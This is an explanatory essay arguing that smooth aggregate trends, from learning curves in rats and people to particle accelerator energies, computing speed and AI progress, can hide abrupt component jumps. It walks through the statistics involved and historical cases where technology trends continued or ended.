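A bottleneck can also make progress smoother, because overall progress is only as lumpy as progress in the part that limits it. If engineers widened every lock by a few centimetres at a time, the largest boat that could pass would also widen by a few centimetres at a time. Large jumps in the width of other locks would have no effect as long as the narrowest lock remained the limit.

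### When the jumps run out

Independent jumps can average out even while growth slows down. Suppose a machine has 100 parts, and engineers can make one equally valuable improvement to each. Each year, every unimproved part has about a 10% chance of being improved. At first the engineers complete about ten improvements a year. After ten years they complete fewer than four a year, and after twenty, little more than one.

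The total follows a smooth curve, passing 63 improvements after ten years and 86 after twenty. The curve is smooth because the improvements are independent, but it levels off as engineers run out of parts to improve. Similarly, the average in the class of a hundred pupils stops rising once every pupil has learned long division.

A field can maintain its growth rate for a while by putting more people to work on the remaining improvements, but then the trend depends on continued growth in effort.

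### Why machine learning might look smooth

Averaging may explain a puzzle that Greenblatt (2021) raised in *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Machine learning seems to have had relatively few meaningful advances, so one might expect each to cause a spike in performance. Yet Greenblatt's impression was that progress in many heavily researched areas had been fairly consistent from year to year. He presented the post as exploratory and did not argue for either premise.

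The title uses a term from the same forum, LessWrong. According to *Gears-Level*, a gears-level model makes predictions about a system's internals that someone could disprove by looking inside, even if the model predicted all the system's outward behaviour correctly. An explanation of smooth progress should therefore make predictions about the components as well as the trend.

One of Greenblatt's explanations is that progress consists of many discoveries that each have a small impact. This is close to the economist Robin Hanson's view that most innovation comes in small pieces. For the explanation to work, discoveries must come at a high and steady rate, their sizes must not have a heavy tail, and they must have little correlation with each other. They could all concern one part of a system and still average out just as well. Researchers could test the explanation by estimating the gain from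 each discovery over some period and calculating the effective number. An effective number of three or four would count against the explanation, even if the list included hundreds of discoveries. If the explanation is right, the few best-known advances supplied only a modest share of the total gain.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post found this explanation the most convincing and added that fluctuations should shrink as more people search, since each has a roughly independent chance of finding something. By the formula, twice as many discoveries a year would cut the relative fluctuation by about 29%. The reduction would be smaller if the newcomers all pursued the same few ideas. The commenter also suggested that researchers find the high-impact discoveries early, partly because there are more ways to stumble on them. That would remove the large jumps from later progress, but it would also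 slow the trend unless the number of discoveries rose fast enough to make up for their smaller size.

Another explanation is that people work on many parts of AI systems at the same time. Greenblatt compares these systems to aircraft, but doubts that the comparison holds for the models themselves, whose designs he describes as fairly uniform and not very complex. He sees more scope for this kind of parallel work in hardware, optimised code and methods for spreading training over many computers. Speed gains from these sources largely multiply, so they add on a logarithmic scale, as averaging requires.

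Greenblatt considers hardware especially likely to improve smoothly, and suggests that AI progress could be smooth as a result, as long as computing power is the limiting factor. This would hold even if there were few independent discoveries. A steady contributor also makes total progress smoother when it is only one of several. If hardware supplied a steady 60% of progress on a logarithmic scale, and the other 40% came from discoveries that fluctuated by half, the total would fluctuate by only 20%.

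Greenblatt's third candidate is knowledge. People learn at fairly stable rates, so a field's total knowledge may grow steadily and determine how fast it produces results. This could explain steady progress even in fields with bottlenecks, and he mentions mathematics as a possible example. But if a result becomes possible only once researchers have every piece of a proof, their knowledge can grow smoothly while results arrive in jumps. Researchers also learn from the same papers, so their progress isn't fully independent. Greenblatt thinks this explanation would be very hard to test, which makes it the least mechanistic of the three.

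He also leaves open the possibility that some unidentified factor steadies progress in many fields, or that people expect more unevenness than they should. The second explanation is plausible for fields with many advances of similar size. If a field averages twenty equal jumps every five years, its total progress over five years will be within about 22% of the expected value roughly two times out of three. A change of slope that small is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart.

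## Why a smooth total does not show smooth parts

A smooth trend does not show that the advances behind it were gradual, because every rising curve is the average of some set of sudden jumps.

### Every rising curve is an average of steps

Take any curve F that rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. Now imagine a large group of learners, each of whom scores 0 until a certain date and 1 from then on. The group's average score at time t is the fraction of learners whose date has passed. If the dates follow the curve, so that a fraction F(t) of them fall at or before each time t, the average is exactly F(t). In symbols:

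F(t) = ∫ 1[t ≥ u] dF(u)

Here 1[t ≥ u] is a step, equal to 0 before date u and 1 from then on, and dF(u) is the amount by which the curve rises at u. The formula puts many steps where the curve is steep and few where it is flat. It works for a straight line, a logistic curve or an upside-down plot of a neural network's smoothly falling training error. It also works for a measure that rises from 40 to 900, if the measure is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting 40 and dividing by 860.

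The average of a finite group can be very close to F. If there are N learners and the i-th jumps when F reaches (i − ½)/N, the average never differs from F by more than 1/(2N).

Two invented classes of 1,000 pupils each improve in different ways. In the gradual class, every pupil's score follows the same logistic curve, with its midpoint on day 100 and a width of ten days. In the sudden class, each pupil's score jumps from 0 to 100 overnight. The first jump is on day 24 and the last on day 176, and they are timed so that the share of pupils who have jumped follows the same curve.

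| Day | Average in both classes | Gradual class | Sudden class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.8 | all 1,000 score 1.8 | 982 score 0, 18 score 100 |
| 80 | 11.9 | all 1,000 score 11.9 | 881 score 0, 119 score 100 |
| 100 | 50 | all 1,000 score 50 | 500 score 0, 500 score 100 |
| 120 | 88.1 | all 1,000 score 88.1 | 119 score 0, 881 score 100 |

The two averages never differ by more than 0.05 points, so a head teacher who saw only the averages could not tell the classes apart. The individual marks from day 80 would be enough to distinguish them.

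These two classes are the extremes of a family of classes that all have the same average curve. If all pupils in a class follow logistic curves of the same width, that width can be anything from zero to ten days, as long as their midpoints are spread out by the right amount. With a width of five days, for example, the midpoints need a standard deviation of about 16 days.

The average does limit how slow the parts can be. Each pupil's progress is spread over time, with some variance around its average date. The variance of the class's progress is the average of the pupils' own variances plus the variance of their average dates. Since the second part can't be negative, pupils can't typically take longer to learn than the class average takes to rise, though they can be faster by any amount. So a trend that took 40 years to rise is some evidence against components that typically took 80 years,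 but no evidence against components that took a week.

### A straight-line fit doesn't help

Forecasters often support a trend by reporting its R-squared, the share of the variation in a measure that a fitted line accounts for. A value of 1 means a perfect fit. A series that rises in regular steps can have a high R-squared, so a high value does not show that progress was steady.

Suppose a measure climbs through n equally spaced levels and stays on each for the same length of time. Let x be the time, in units of one level's duration, and y the number of steps completed so far. Then x = y + u, where u is the fraction of the current level's duration that has passed. If the readings are frequent and evenly spaced, u takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often on every level, so it has no correlation with y. The variance of y is (n² − 1)/12 and that of u is 1/12, which makes the variance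 of x equal to n²/12. The covariance of x and y is just the variance of y, so:

R² = Var(y)² / [Var(x) × Var(y)] = Var(y)/Var(x) = 1 − 1/n²

A straight line fitted to two flat levels separated by a single jump has an R-squared of 0.75. With five levels the R-squared is 0.96, and with seven it is 0.98, the same figure METR reported for its trend in AI time horizons.

Sparse data make the fit look even better. With m readings on each level, the formula becomes (n² − 1)/(n² − 1/m²). At one reading per level this equals 1, because the readings lie on a straight line and the flat stretches no longer appear in the data.

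Lengthening the staircase has a similar effect. Extending it from seven levels to fourteen raises its R-squared to 0.995, although every step is as abrupt as before. R-squared compares departures from the line with the overall spread of the data, and a longer staircase increases the spread while the steps stay the same size. A measure that rises steadily over the same range as the seven-level staircase, but that researchers read with a random error of about 0.29 of a step, also has an R-squared of 0.98.

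The differences between the data and the line are more informative. They form a sawtooth if the data follow a staircase, and scatter without a pattern if they come from random error. An analyst can see the sawtooth only with several readings at each level of the staircase.

### What individual learners did

Psychologists have worried about this problem since at least the 1930s. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022), a review of how animals learn for rewards, quotes Krechevsky's insistence in that decade that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying the individual. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, William Estes warned in a classic 1956 paper that a mean curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual curves, and concluded that averaged data generally can't reveal the form of individual learning. The same article applies this to research on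 people learning to sort items by a rule. They may discover the rule suddenly but at different times, so the average at any stage includes both people who know the rule and people who don't.

Bower (1961), in *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, took sudden learning as his starting point. In a paired-associate task, people learn which response goes with which stimulus. Bower assumed that a person guesses at random until the pair sinks in, all at once. If there are two possible responses and an unlearned pair has a 30% chance of sinking in on each trial, the probability of a correct answer on trial n is:

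1 − 0.5 × 0.7^(n−1)

This gives 50%, 65%, 76%, 83% and so on, a smooth curve that doesn't show the jumps. Bower derived many other predictions from the same assumptions and found that they agreed very well with his experiment. Those predictions matter because a model in which each pair grows gradually stronger can produce the same average curve.

The sudden and gradual models of learning predict different success rates on the trials before a learner's last error on an item. If learning is sudden, the learner is still guessing during those trials, so the success rate should stay flat, whereas under gradual learning it should rise. *A fundamental property of all or none models* applied four statistical tests of the sudden model to data from seven experiments, which covered concept formation in children, paired-associate and probability learning in adults, and rats in a T-shaped maze. The results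 substantially supported the model, but some of the success rates before the last error were not flat, so sudden learning did not describe everything in those experiments.

The best-known modern argument for abrupt learning concerns conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts food or some other event. Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam argued in 2004 that the familiar gradual learning curve is an artifact of averaging over animals. They surveyed individual records from a variety of conditioning experiments and found that responses emerged more abruptly than the gradual theory predicts. In *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, Harris (2011) accepted the logic of the argument. He pointed out that if each animal had the same chance of an abrupt jump in responding at any time, the average would be the same exponential curve that standard gradual theories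 predict. But he doubted that individual animals jump this way, and tested the question on rats.

Harris trained 23 rats for 18 days. Twenty times a day, each rat heard or saw a 30-second signal and then received a food pellet. Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray during the signal and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it. The group's daily average fitted an exponential almost perfectly (R-squared 0.99). To examine the rats individually, he fitted each rat's 360 trials with a Weibull function, as Gallistel and his colleagues had suggested, because this curve can form either a gradual rise or a near-vertical step. He left out one rat that had almost stopped responding.

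The remaining 22 rats took an average of 129 trials, or more than six days of training, to go from 10% to 90% of their final response rate. Individual rats took between 7 and 357 trials. When Harris used a fixed baseline instead of the count just before each signal, the average fell to 97 trials, still far from a step. An exponential curve with a threshold, below which learning has no visible effect on behaviour, fitted the individual records as well as the more flexible Weibull function did.

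Harris also found a flaw in one method for detecting jumps. An algorithm from the 2004 study locates the "change point" at which an animal's response rate shifts most abruptly. When Harris aligned the rats' records at their change points and averaged them, a sharp step appeared, as it had in an earlier experiment by Morris and Bouton. He then simulated 22 rats that learned gradually, with random noise of about the size he saw in the real animals, and the same procedure produced almost the same step. The algorithm tends to place the change point where chance has made two neighbouring trials very different, so averaging records aligned there produces a step even if every animal learned gradually.

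Harris's data are strong evidence against a single large jump in most of these rats, but weaker evidence against several smaller ones. A rat's response rate varied from trial to trial by about half its final level, and the fitted curves explained only 30% of the variation on average. A rat that improved in five or six separate steps would have been hard to distinguish from one that improved continuously, for the same reason that the sudden class resembles the gradual one. Harris also cites a study in which Kehoe and colleagues observed individual rabbits' eyelid responses growing continuously in size, so gradual learning is not limited to his rats.

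Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe experiments in which mice learned to lick at one tone for water and to ignore another. On ordinary trials, the mice improved slowly and at very different speeds. The researchers also inserted a few "probe" trials with no water available. The mice told the tones apart much earlier on those trials, and improved rapidly over a few dozen trials. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the animals learn the rule quickly but take longer to show it, perhaps because thirst or exploration interferes. They report nearly the same pattern in rats and ferrets.

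A finer measure can also reveal gradual change that a coarse one misses. The timing of their licks showed that the mice had begun to hesitate long before a simple count of licks showed that they were learning about the unrewarded tone.

People also differ in whether they improve steadily or suddenly. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing* sorted individual climbers' learning curves by eye, using a measure of how jerkily they moved. It found steady improvement in four climbers, sudden improvement in two and possibly a third, and no improvement in one. No single pattern describes the whole group, and the group's average curve would not describe any individual climber.

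### Averages with a shape of their own

Averaging can also produce a type of curve that no individual follows. The most famous case is the power law of practice, in which the time people take to do a task falls as a power of the amount of practice. Under a power law, each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same percentage, while under an exponential law each additional hour does. The difference matters to theories of learning because a power law implies that the learning process itself slows down.

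Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued in 2000 that an exponential curve describes individual learners better than a power law does. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) summarizes their argument that the power law was an artifact of averaging over people who each followed an exponential curve.

The mathematics is short. Suppose each learner starts with the same amount of excess time, meaning time above the fastest they will ever achieve, and that a learner with rate k has a fraction e^(−kt) of it left after t sessions. Let the rates vary between learners according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive numbers, with shape a and scale θ. Its density is:

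k^(a−1) × e^(−k/θ) / [Γ(a) × θ^a]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability equal to 1. To average over learners, multiply this density by e^(−kt) and integrate over k. The two exponentials combine into e^(−kq), with q = t + 1/θ. The integral of k^(a−1) × e^(−kq) from zero to infinity is Γ(a)/q^a, so:

average excess = 1/(θq)^a = (1 + θt)^(−a)

Once θt is large, this is very nearly proportional to t^(−a), a power law.

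With a = 1 and θ = 0.1, for example, the average learner's excess time falls at a rate of 10% a session. The group's average excess falls to 50% after ten sessions, 10% after 90 and 1% after 990. A single learner with the average rate would be down to about 0.01% after 90 sessions. The group's rate of improvement drops from 10% a session at the start to 1% by session 90, even though no individual's rate has changed. By then the fast learners have little excess left, so almost all that remains belongs to the slow ones.

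The result depends on some learners having rates very close to zero. If every learner's rate were above some positive minimum, the average would eventually fall at least as fast as an exponential with that minimum rate. The gamma distribution isn't essential. In *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape*, Murre (2023) analyses several distributions of learning rates and finds that averages of exponentials tend towards power functions, while averages of power functions tend towards log-power functions. Logarithmic curves keep their shape because their parameters only multiply or shift the curve, whereas an exponential's rate is in the exponent, so averaging exponentials with different rates does not give another exponential.

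A study of surgical training shows how an average can mislead in this way. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, three groups of participants tied the same kind of knot with keyhole-surgery instruments 69 times in a row. A single exponential fitted most individual records, but a curve with a fast early phase and a slow later one fitted each group's average much better. Someone who saw only the averages might have looked for two stages of learning in each person, although a mixture of quick and slow learners could produce the same curve.

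Individual practice curves ruled out the power law, but they did not settle whether the exponential should replace it. Anderson (1999) notes another objection to the power law, that many analysts had fitted it without allowing for a minimum time that practice cannot remove. *Refining the Law of Practice* compared the candidate laws again, with methods that allow for some being more flexible than others, and favoured a delayed exponential in a clear majority of tasks.

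In technology, an average can slow down even if no component does. If a whole field has diminishing returns, every method in it might have diminishing returns, or the field might be a mixture of quick gains that have finished and slow ones that continue.

### What can reveal the parts

Records of the individual parts are the most direct evidence of whether those parts improved smoothly. One day's marks were enough to tell the two invented classes apart. For a technology, the equivalent would be the performance history of each design or method, including early versions that were still worse than what was already in use.

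Component records are usually noisier than averages. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, treat the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off between different risks. In Harris's data, for example, an average over 22 rats hides the differences between them, but one rat's record is so noisy that even the shape of its learning curve is uncertain. Researchers who line up components at their most dramatic moments should use one set of readings to choose the moment and another to measure the jump. Otherwise they risk creating an artificial step like the one Harris found in his simulation.

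More frequent readings can help reveal jumps even without component data. If a field makes five jumps a year at random times, fewer than 1% of years will pass without one, so annual data will show continuous growth. Monthly data will show no progress in about two months out of three. But smoothing the data can hide this detail again. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* gives an example with 20 subjects who learned over several sessions. A standard moving average taken across the breaks between sessions produced a smooth S-curve that masked the effects of those breaks.

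The remaining clue is the noise around the trend, which grows with the size of the jumps. If random jumps of size h arrive at an average rate of L a year, the mean yearly gain is L × E[h], where E denotes an average over jumps, and the variance is L × E[h²]. Dividing the variance by the mean removes the unknown rate:

variance of yearly gains / mean yearly gain = E[h²] / E[h]

If a measure gains 10 points a year on average, with a variance of 20, the ratio of variance to mean is 2, so equal jumps would be worth 2 points each and occur five times a year on average. The same effect in electric circuits is called shot noise, where the fluctuations of a current depend on the charge of each electron.

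If the jumps are unequal, the ratio of variance to mean overstates their average size, because large jumps count for more. Suppose jumps arrive at random, averaging ten a year, and their sizes are exponentially distributed with an average of 1. Yearly progress then has a mean of 10 and a variance of 20, the same as if equal jumps of size 2 arrived at random five times a year on average. The effective number of jumps a year, which is the squared mean divided by the variance, is five in both cases. For progress that multiplies, the same calculation should use logarithms.

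The estimate is rough even under ideal conditions. With 20 years of data, the estimated variance would typically be off by about a third, so the implied jump size could easily be 1.3 or 2.7 instead of 2. Several other factors can distort the estimate much more.

The test underestimates the size of jumps that unfold slowly. Suppose each 2-point jump in the example takes place steadily over five years. The variance of yearly gains then falls from 20 to about 3.7, and the test implies 27 jumps a year of 0.37 points each. One sign of this problem is that good years tend to follow good years, because the same advances contribute to both. Measuring gains over longer periods corrects most of the error. Over 25-year periods, the estimated jump size would rise to about 1.9 points, but few technologies have records long enough to include many such periods.

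Measurement error has the opposite effect, making progress look less smooth than it is. A yearly gain is the difference between two readings, so if each reading has an independent error with standard deviation e, the variance of the gains grows by 2e². If a measure rose by exactly 10 points every year and the reading errors were about 3.2 points, the measured gains would have a variance of about 20 and seem to consist of 2-point jumps that never happened. Large gains would also tend to be followed by small ones, because a reading that is too high inflates one year's gain and reduces the next. Measuring gains over longer periods reduces this problem too, because real progress accumulates while the error stays the same size.

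Correlation is harder to correct for. If jumps of 0.2 points always arrive ten at a time, perhaps because one discovery makes them all possible, the test detects jumps of 2 points. A forecaster may find that figure more useful, but it overstates the size of each component. Swings in funding can also produce good and bad years when the underlying work is gradual, and the test would again indicate jumps.

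Regular timing causes the opposite error. If an industry delivers five 2-point jumps every year on a fixed schedule, its yearly gain is always 10 points. The variance is zero, so the test would estimate infinitely many jumps of size zero.

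## Technologies whose trend outlived its generations, and trends that ended

For a few long trends, engineers recorded what each generation of machines could do, so the trend's components don't have to be inferred from the noise. The best-known records are for particle accelerators and computers. Both fields changed their basic technology several times while performance kept rising, though less smoothly than is commonly believed.

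### Where the idea comes from

M. Stanley Livingston, the physicist who built the first cyclotron in the early 1930s, drew one of the first envelope curves. He plotted the energy of each new accelerator against its date and published the chart in 1954, according to *Accelerators and detectors* (Panofsky and Breidenbach, 1999). Sessler (1988) stressed in *New Particle Acceleration Techniques* that the exponential growth in energy belongs to the envelope, "not any particular technique".

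Enrico Fermi presented a similar curve in 1954 and extended it to 1994, which gave about 5,000 TeV (trillion electronvolts). Reaching that energy with the magnets of the day would have taken an accelerator that circled the Earth. In 1986, physicists reached the equivalent of about 1,700 TeV in a ring six kilometres around. Fermi's extrapolation was roughly right, even though he had assumed the wrong technology.

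The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied the idea to science as a whole in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Science had grown by about five orders of magnitude in three centuries, doubling roughly every 18 years. But the foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, puts more weight on the fact that this growth is logistic and must eventually saturate. According to *Big and Small*, Price described three possible outcomes when exponential growth reaches a ceiling: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a new technology or form of organisation starts another period of exponential growth.

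*Big and Small* finds the third outcome in radio telescopes, whose sensitivity has increased about 100,000-fold since 1940. When single huge dishes reached their limit, astronomers switched to arrays of smaller ones. The paper also concludes, in what it calls a rather simplified way, that every active field must still be growing exponentially because the others have died out. If so, anyone who studies only active fields will overestimate how reliably successor technologies arrive.

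Later in the 1960s, the forecaster Robert Ayres developed a forecasting method that extrapolates the envelope instead of the current technology's own curve. Ray Kurzweil made the strongest claim in his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns". He argued that whenever a technology approaches a barrier, people will invent a new technology to cross it, so only the third of Price's outcomes would ever occur.

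### Particle accelerators

The simplest accelerators push particles through a high voltage once. Panofsky and Breidenbach put the limit of this approach at about 10 million electronvolts (MeV). The cyclotron, which Ernest Lawrence proposed in 1930 and got working with Livingston by 1932, uses a lower voltage many times. A magnet bends the particles into a spiral, so they keep returning to the gap where the voltage is applied and get another push each time. But as they approach the speed of light, each turn takes longer and they fall out of step with the voltage.

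Physicists at Berkeley planned to overcome this with a 184-inch cyclotron that would use such high voltages that particles reached full energy before they fell too far behind. During the Second World War, the laboratory had to use the machine to separate isotopes instead. Vladimir Veksler in 1944 and Edwin McMillan in 1945 independently discovered phase stability. With the right timing, a particle that arrives early or late receives a push that brings it back into step, so operators can adjust the frequency as the particles gain energy. The Berkeley team no longer needed such high voltages, and its rebuilt machine reached 190 MeV in 1946.

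The next limit was cost, because particles drift from their path, and with weak focusing builders needed a wide beam pipe with an enormous magnet around it. Nicholas Christofilos discovered strong focusing in 1950, and a group that included Livingston discovered it independently in 1952. Strong focusing alternates magnets that squeeze the beam with magnets that spread it, which makes the beam much narrower overall and allows smaller magnets.

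Hitting a stationary target also wastes most of a fast proton's energy, because the debris carries it forward. The useful collision energy grows only with the square root of the beam energy. Two beams of energy E that meet head on provide the full 2E. Symmetry's *Livingston plot* explains that the chart converts each collider's energy into the beam energy that would produce the same collision with a proton at rest. For a fast beam hitting a proton at rest, the collision energy is about √(2mc² × beam energy), where mc² is the proton's rest energy, 0.938 billion electronvolts (GeV). Setting this equal to 2E gives:

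equivalent energy = 2E²/(mc²)

Doubling a collider's beam energy therefore quadruples its value on the chart.

According to *Big and Small*, the envelope grew ten-billionfold in 60 years, or tenfold every six years. The next table compares the main record holders with a line that rises at this rate from the 1932 cyclotron.

| Year | Machine | Main change | Beam energy | Equivalent energy | Trend line |
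|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Berkeley cyclotron | Repeated pushes | 1.2 MeV | 1.2 MeV | 1.2 MeV |
| 1946 | Berkeley 184-inch | Phase stability | 190 MeV | 190 MeV | 260 MeV |
| 1953 | Brookhaven Cosmotron | Ring with a rising magnetic field | 3.3 GeV | 3.3 GeV | 3.9 GeV |
| 1959 | CERN Proton Synchrotron | Strong focusing | 28 GeV | 28 GeV | 39 GeV |
| 1967 | Serpukhov synchrotron | Larger ring | 70 GeV | 70 GeV | 830 GeV |
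| 1971 | CERN Intersecting Storage Rings | Colliding proton beams | 26 GeV | 1,400 GeV | 3,900 GeV |
| 1981 | CERN proton–antiproton collider | Stored antiprotons | 270 GeV | 155,000 GeV | 180,000 GeV |
| 1986 | Fermilab Tevatron | Superconducting magnets | 900 GeV | 1.7 million GeV | 1.2 million GeV |
| 2009 | Large Hadron Collider (LHC) | Larger ring, stronger magnets | 1,180 GeV | 3 million GeV | 8.3 billion GeV |
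| 2022 | LHC | Same machine, higher energy | 6,800 GeV | 99 million GeV | 1.2 trillion GeV |

Until 1986, all but one of these machines set their records within a factor of three of the line. The exception was the Serpukhov synchrotron, which was larger than its predecessors but used the same principles. By 1970 the line was nearly 40 times higher than the record, which was about nine years behind. Physicists had proposed colliding beams in the 1950s and built small electron colliders in the 1960s. When CERN collided protons in 1971, the record rose twentyfold, equal to almost eight years of progress at the old rate. The actual collision energy rose only about 4.5-fold. Much of the leap therefore comes from the unit used in the chart.

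None of these steps was large enough to count as a substantial discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) tested particle energy, collision energy and a measure of relativistic speed, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in any of them. The result depends partly on the trend line. In *Physics Today* in 1980, Panofsky estimated the growth at tenfold every seven years. Against a trend line with that slope, the 1981 collider would have been almost eight years ahead instead of slightly behind.

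Progress then slowed sharply. The Tevatron held the record, at 0.98 TeV, until November 2009, when the LHC reached 1.18 TeV per beam (beamjockey, *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve*, 2009). The record on the chart rose 57-fold between 1986 and 2022, a gain that would have taken about eleven years at the old rate instead of 36. AI Impacts' method doesn't capture this shortfall because it measures only gains above the trend.

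The next generation, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, was already under construction when the trend broke. Its 20 TeV beams would have been equivalent to about 850 million GeV on the chart, enough to stay on the trend line until about 2003. The US Congress cancelled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion.

The cost of record-energy machines had been rising all along. According to Panofsky and Breidenbach, new technologies cut the cost per unit of beam energy by about four orders of magnitude, but beam energy rose by about ten, so the cost of a record machine rose roughly a millionfold. Price had described how science gets past such limits by moving from individual researchers to institutes, then to national and international facilities. The LHC was already an international project, so there is no higher level to fund the next machine.

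### Computing

Electromechanical computers were limited in speed because relays or rotating parts had to move for every operation. The Harvard Mark I, which began work in 1944, performed about three additions a second. The vacuum tube, which has no moving parts, had existed since 1906, but tubes burned out, and few engineers trusted a machine that needed thousands of them. ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania unveiled in February 1946, used about 18,000 tubes and performed 5,000 additions a second.

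That is a gain of about 1,700-fold in a year and a half. At the later pace of Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, it would have taken about 21 years, so the gain came almost 20 years early even by that fast trend. Computing is the standard example of smooth exponential growth, but its first change of generation was abrupt. The gain in finished work was smaller, because operators could need days to rewire ENIAC for a new problem. Still, the economist William Nordhaus, who compiled a long series on computing performance, also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War.

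The next change, from vacuum tubes to transistors, was gentler. By the late 1950s, each of the US air-defence system's computers contained about 50,000 tubes, and adding more made them hotter and harder to maintain. Bell Labs had built a transistor in December 1947, but early transistors were expensive and unreliable. In late 1959, IBM delivered the 7090, a transistor version of a tube computer it had introduced the year before. The 7090 was about six times as fast and cost about half as much to rent. This twelvefold gain in speed per dollar equalled about seven years of progress at the rate of Moore's law. Because it came only about a year after the tube version, the discontinuity was about six years.

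Transistor computers also reached a limit, because workers had to connect the parts individually. The fastest machine of 1964, the CDC 6600, contained about 400,000 transistors. Jack Kilby had demonstrated an integrated circuit, with several components on one piece of semiconductor, in 1958. The first large customers for integrated circuits were the Minuteman missile and Apollo programmes, which paid high prices for small, reliable parts. Ordinary computers adopted them as prices fell. The waves that Burg and Ausubel found in Intel's chip density are smaller generations within this last generation, the integrated circuit.

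Another stall came around 2004, when processors running at nearly 4 billion cycles a second became too hot to speed up much further. Manufacturers kept doubling the number of transistors but used them to put several processors on each chip. Programs that could use only one processor no longer got faster at the old rate.

### Why successors can arrive on time

A new technology has to compete with one that is still improving. As long as the incumbent improves quickly, few customers will pay for an immature alternative and few investors will support it. Once the incumbent stalls, the alternative becomes more valuable even if it hasn't changed. Many successors already exist by then, which helps explain why they so often take off just as their predecessors level off.

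Vacuum tubes existed for almost 40 years before they replaced relays in computers, and transistors existed for about twelve years before IBM's transistorized 7090. The linear accelerator was delayed for a different reason. David Sloan and Lawrence built one in 1931, but radio sources then had such low frequencies that it could accelerate only slow, heavy ions. The microwave cavity, which William Hansen invented in 1937, helped make linear accelerators for electrons practical. Builders of circular machines also used cavities to replace the energy that particles lose on each turn.

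Research money also goes to whatever is holding the field back. Around 1980, a report for the US Department of Energy suggested spending perhaps 4% of the operating resources of high-energy physics on long-range accelerator research. Accelerator builders used the Livingston chart to argue for new methods, and Sessler asked what it would take to stay anywhere near the curve.

The semiconductor industry organised this feedback more formally than any other. American companies published a shared roadmap in 1992, and an international version followed in the late 1990s. The roadmap listed what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve in each future year. It marked requirements in red if nobody yet knew how to manufacture a solution, so every supplier could see the next bottleneck years in advance. In 2012 the rival chip makers Intel, TSMC and Samsung committed about €1.4 billion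 to research at ASML, the Dutch company developing the next machines for printing circuits.

Chip makers began using ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines in mass production only around 2019, more than a decade later than the industry had first planned. Until then, they kept shrinking their circuits with the older method by printing some layers in several passes, which was slower and more expensive.

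Feedback makes a trend steadier than independent jumps would, because a field that puts more money into a late component can partly catch up. But it also makes the advances depend on each other. The delay in extreme ultraviolet light affected every leading chip maker at once, and a single decision by Congress removed the next generation of accelerators. A steady record in such a field is weak evidence that many separate advances support the trend. As the invented chart showed, a late successor can lower the total permanently if all later technologies build on it.

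### Two trends that stopped

The airspeed record rose from 755 km/h in 1939, set by a propeller plane, to 975 km/h in 1945, set by a jet. It reached 1,822 km/h in 1956 and 3,332 km/h in 1965. A Lockheed SR-71 flew at 3,530 km/h in July 1976, and no aircraft has beaten that record since. Astral Codex Ten attributes the plateau to the limits of ramjets, engines that compress incoming air only through their forward speed.

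The SR-71 used turbojets with afterburners. At high speed, part of the air bypassed the engine's core and the intake did much of the compression, which is probably why people compare these engines to ramjets. Heat in the engines and airframe limited the aircraft's speed, and ramjets can fly considerably faster. The rocket-powered X-15 had already carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached about 11,000 km/h in 2004 with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic. Neither counts for the record, because a larger aircraft carried each into the air. The post is therefore wrong about the physical limit but right that nobody wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for one.

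The airspeed record grew by about 6% a year from 1939 to 1965. At that rate it would have passed 28,000 km/h around 2002, and anything that fast is in orbit rather than flying. A forecaster in 1965 could therefore have worked out that the trend had to end within about four decades, but not that the record would rise by only another 6% in total.

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of production, uses nails as an example of a succession that ended. Nails once accounted for about half a percent of US GDP. Machines that cut nails from iron plate replaced blacksmiths, and machines that shaped nails from steel wire later replaced the cutting machines. Such innovations cut the price by more than 90%. The price stopped falling around the middle of the 20th century and has since risen slightly.

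The fall in price may itself have helped to end the trend. When spending on nails was a noticeable share of national income, a cheaper way to make them was worth a great deal. After a tenfold fall in price, another halving would have saved builders very little, especially compared with the wages of the workers who hammered them. Inventors turned to reducing that labor cost instead, and nail guns came into use in the 1950s. The cost of driving a nail would therefore have kept falling after the price of nails stopped.

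### Can anyone see the end coming?

Forecasters who fit an S-curve to a growing trend usually predict its end too soon. Sandberg and colleagues found that the fits tend to place the inflection point close to the present. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so the estimated ceiling is about twice the current level, wherever the data stop. They recommend treating this estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth meets strong resistance early.

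In 1956, M. King Hubbert forecast that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak since then, but production has kept rising. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. Just over a year later, the count was at least ten times that number.

Sandberg and colleagues also ran a small simulation 500 times. Each time, they took five readings from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random noise and estimated the ceiling. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the researchers supplied the true growth rate. However, they had assumed from the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so the average estimate would have been exactly 1 with no data at all. The simulation therefore shows the direction of the bias better than it shows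 how well early data can reveal a ceiling.

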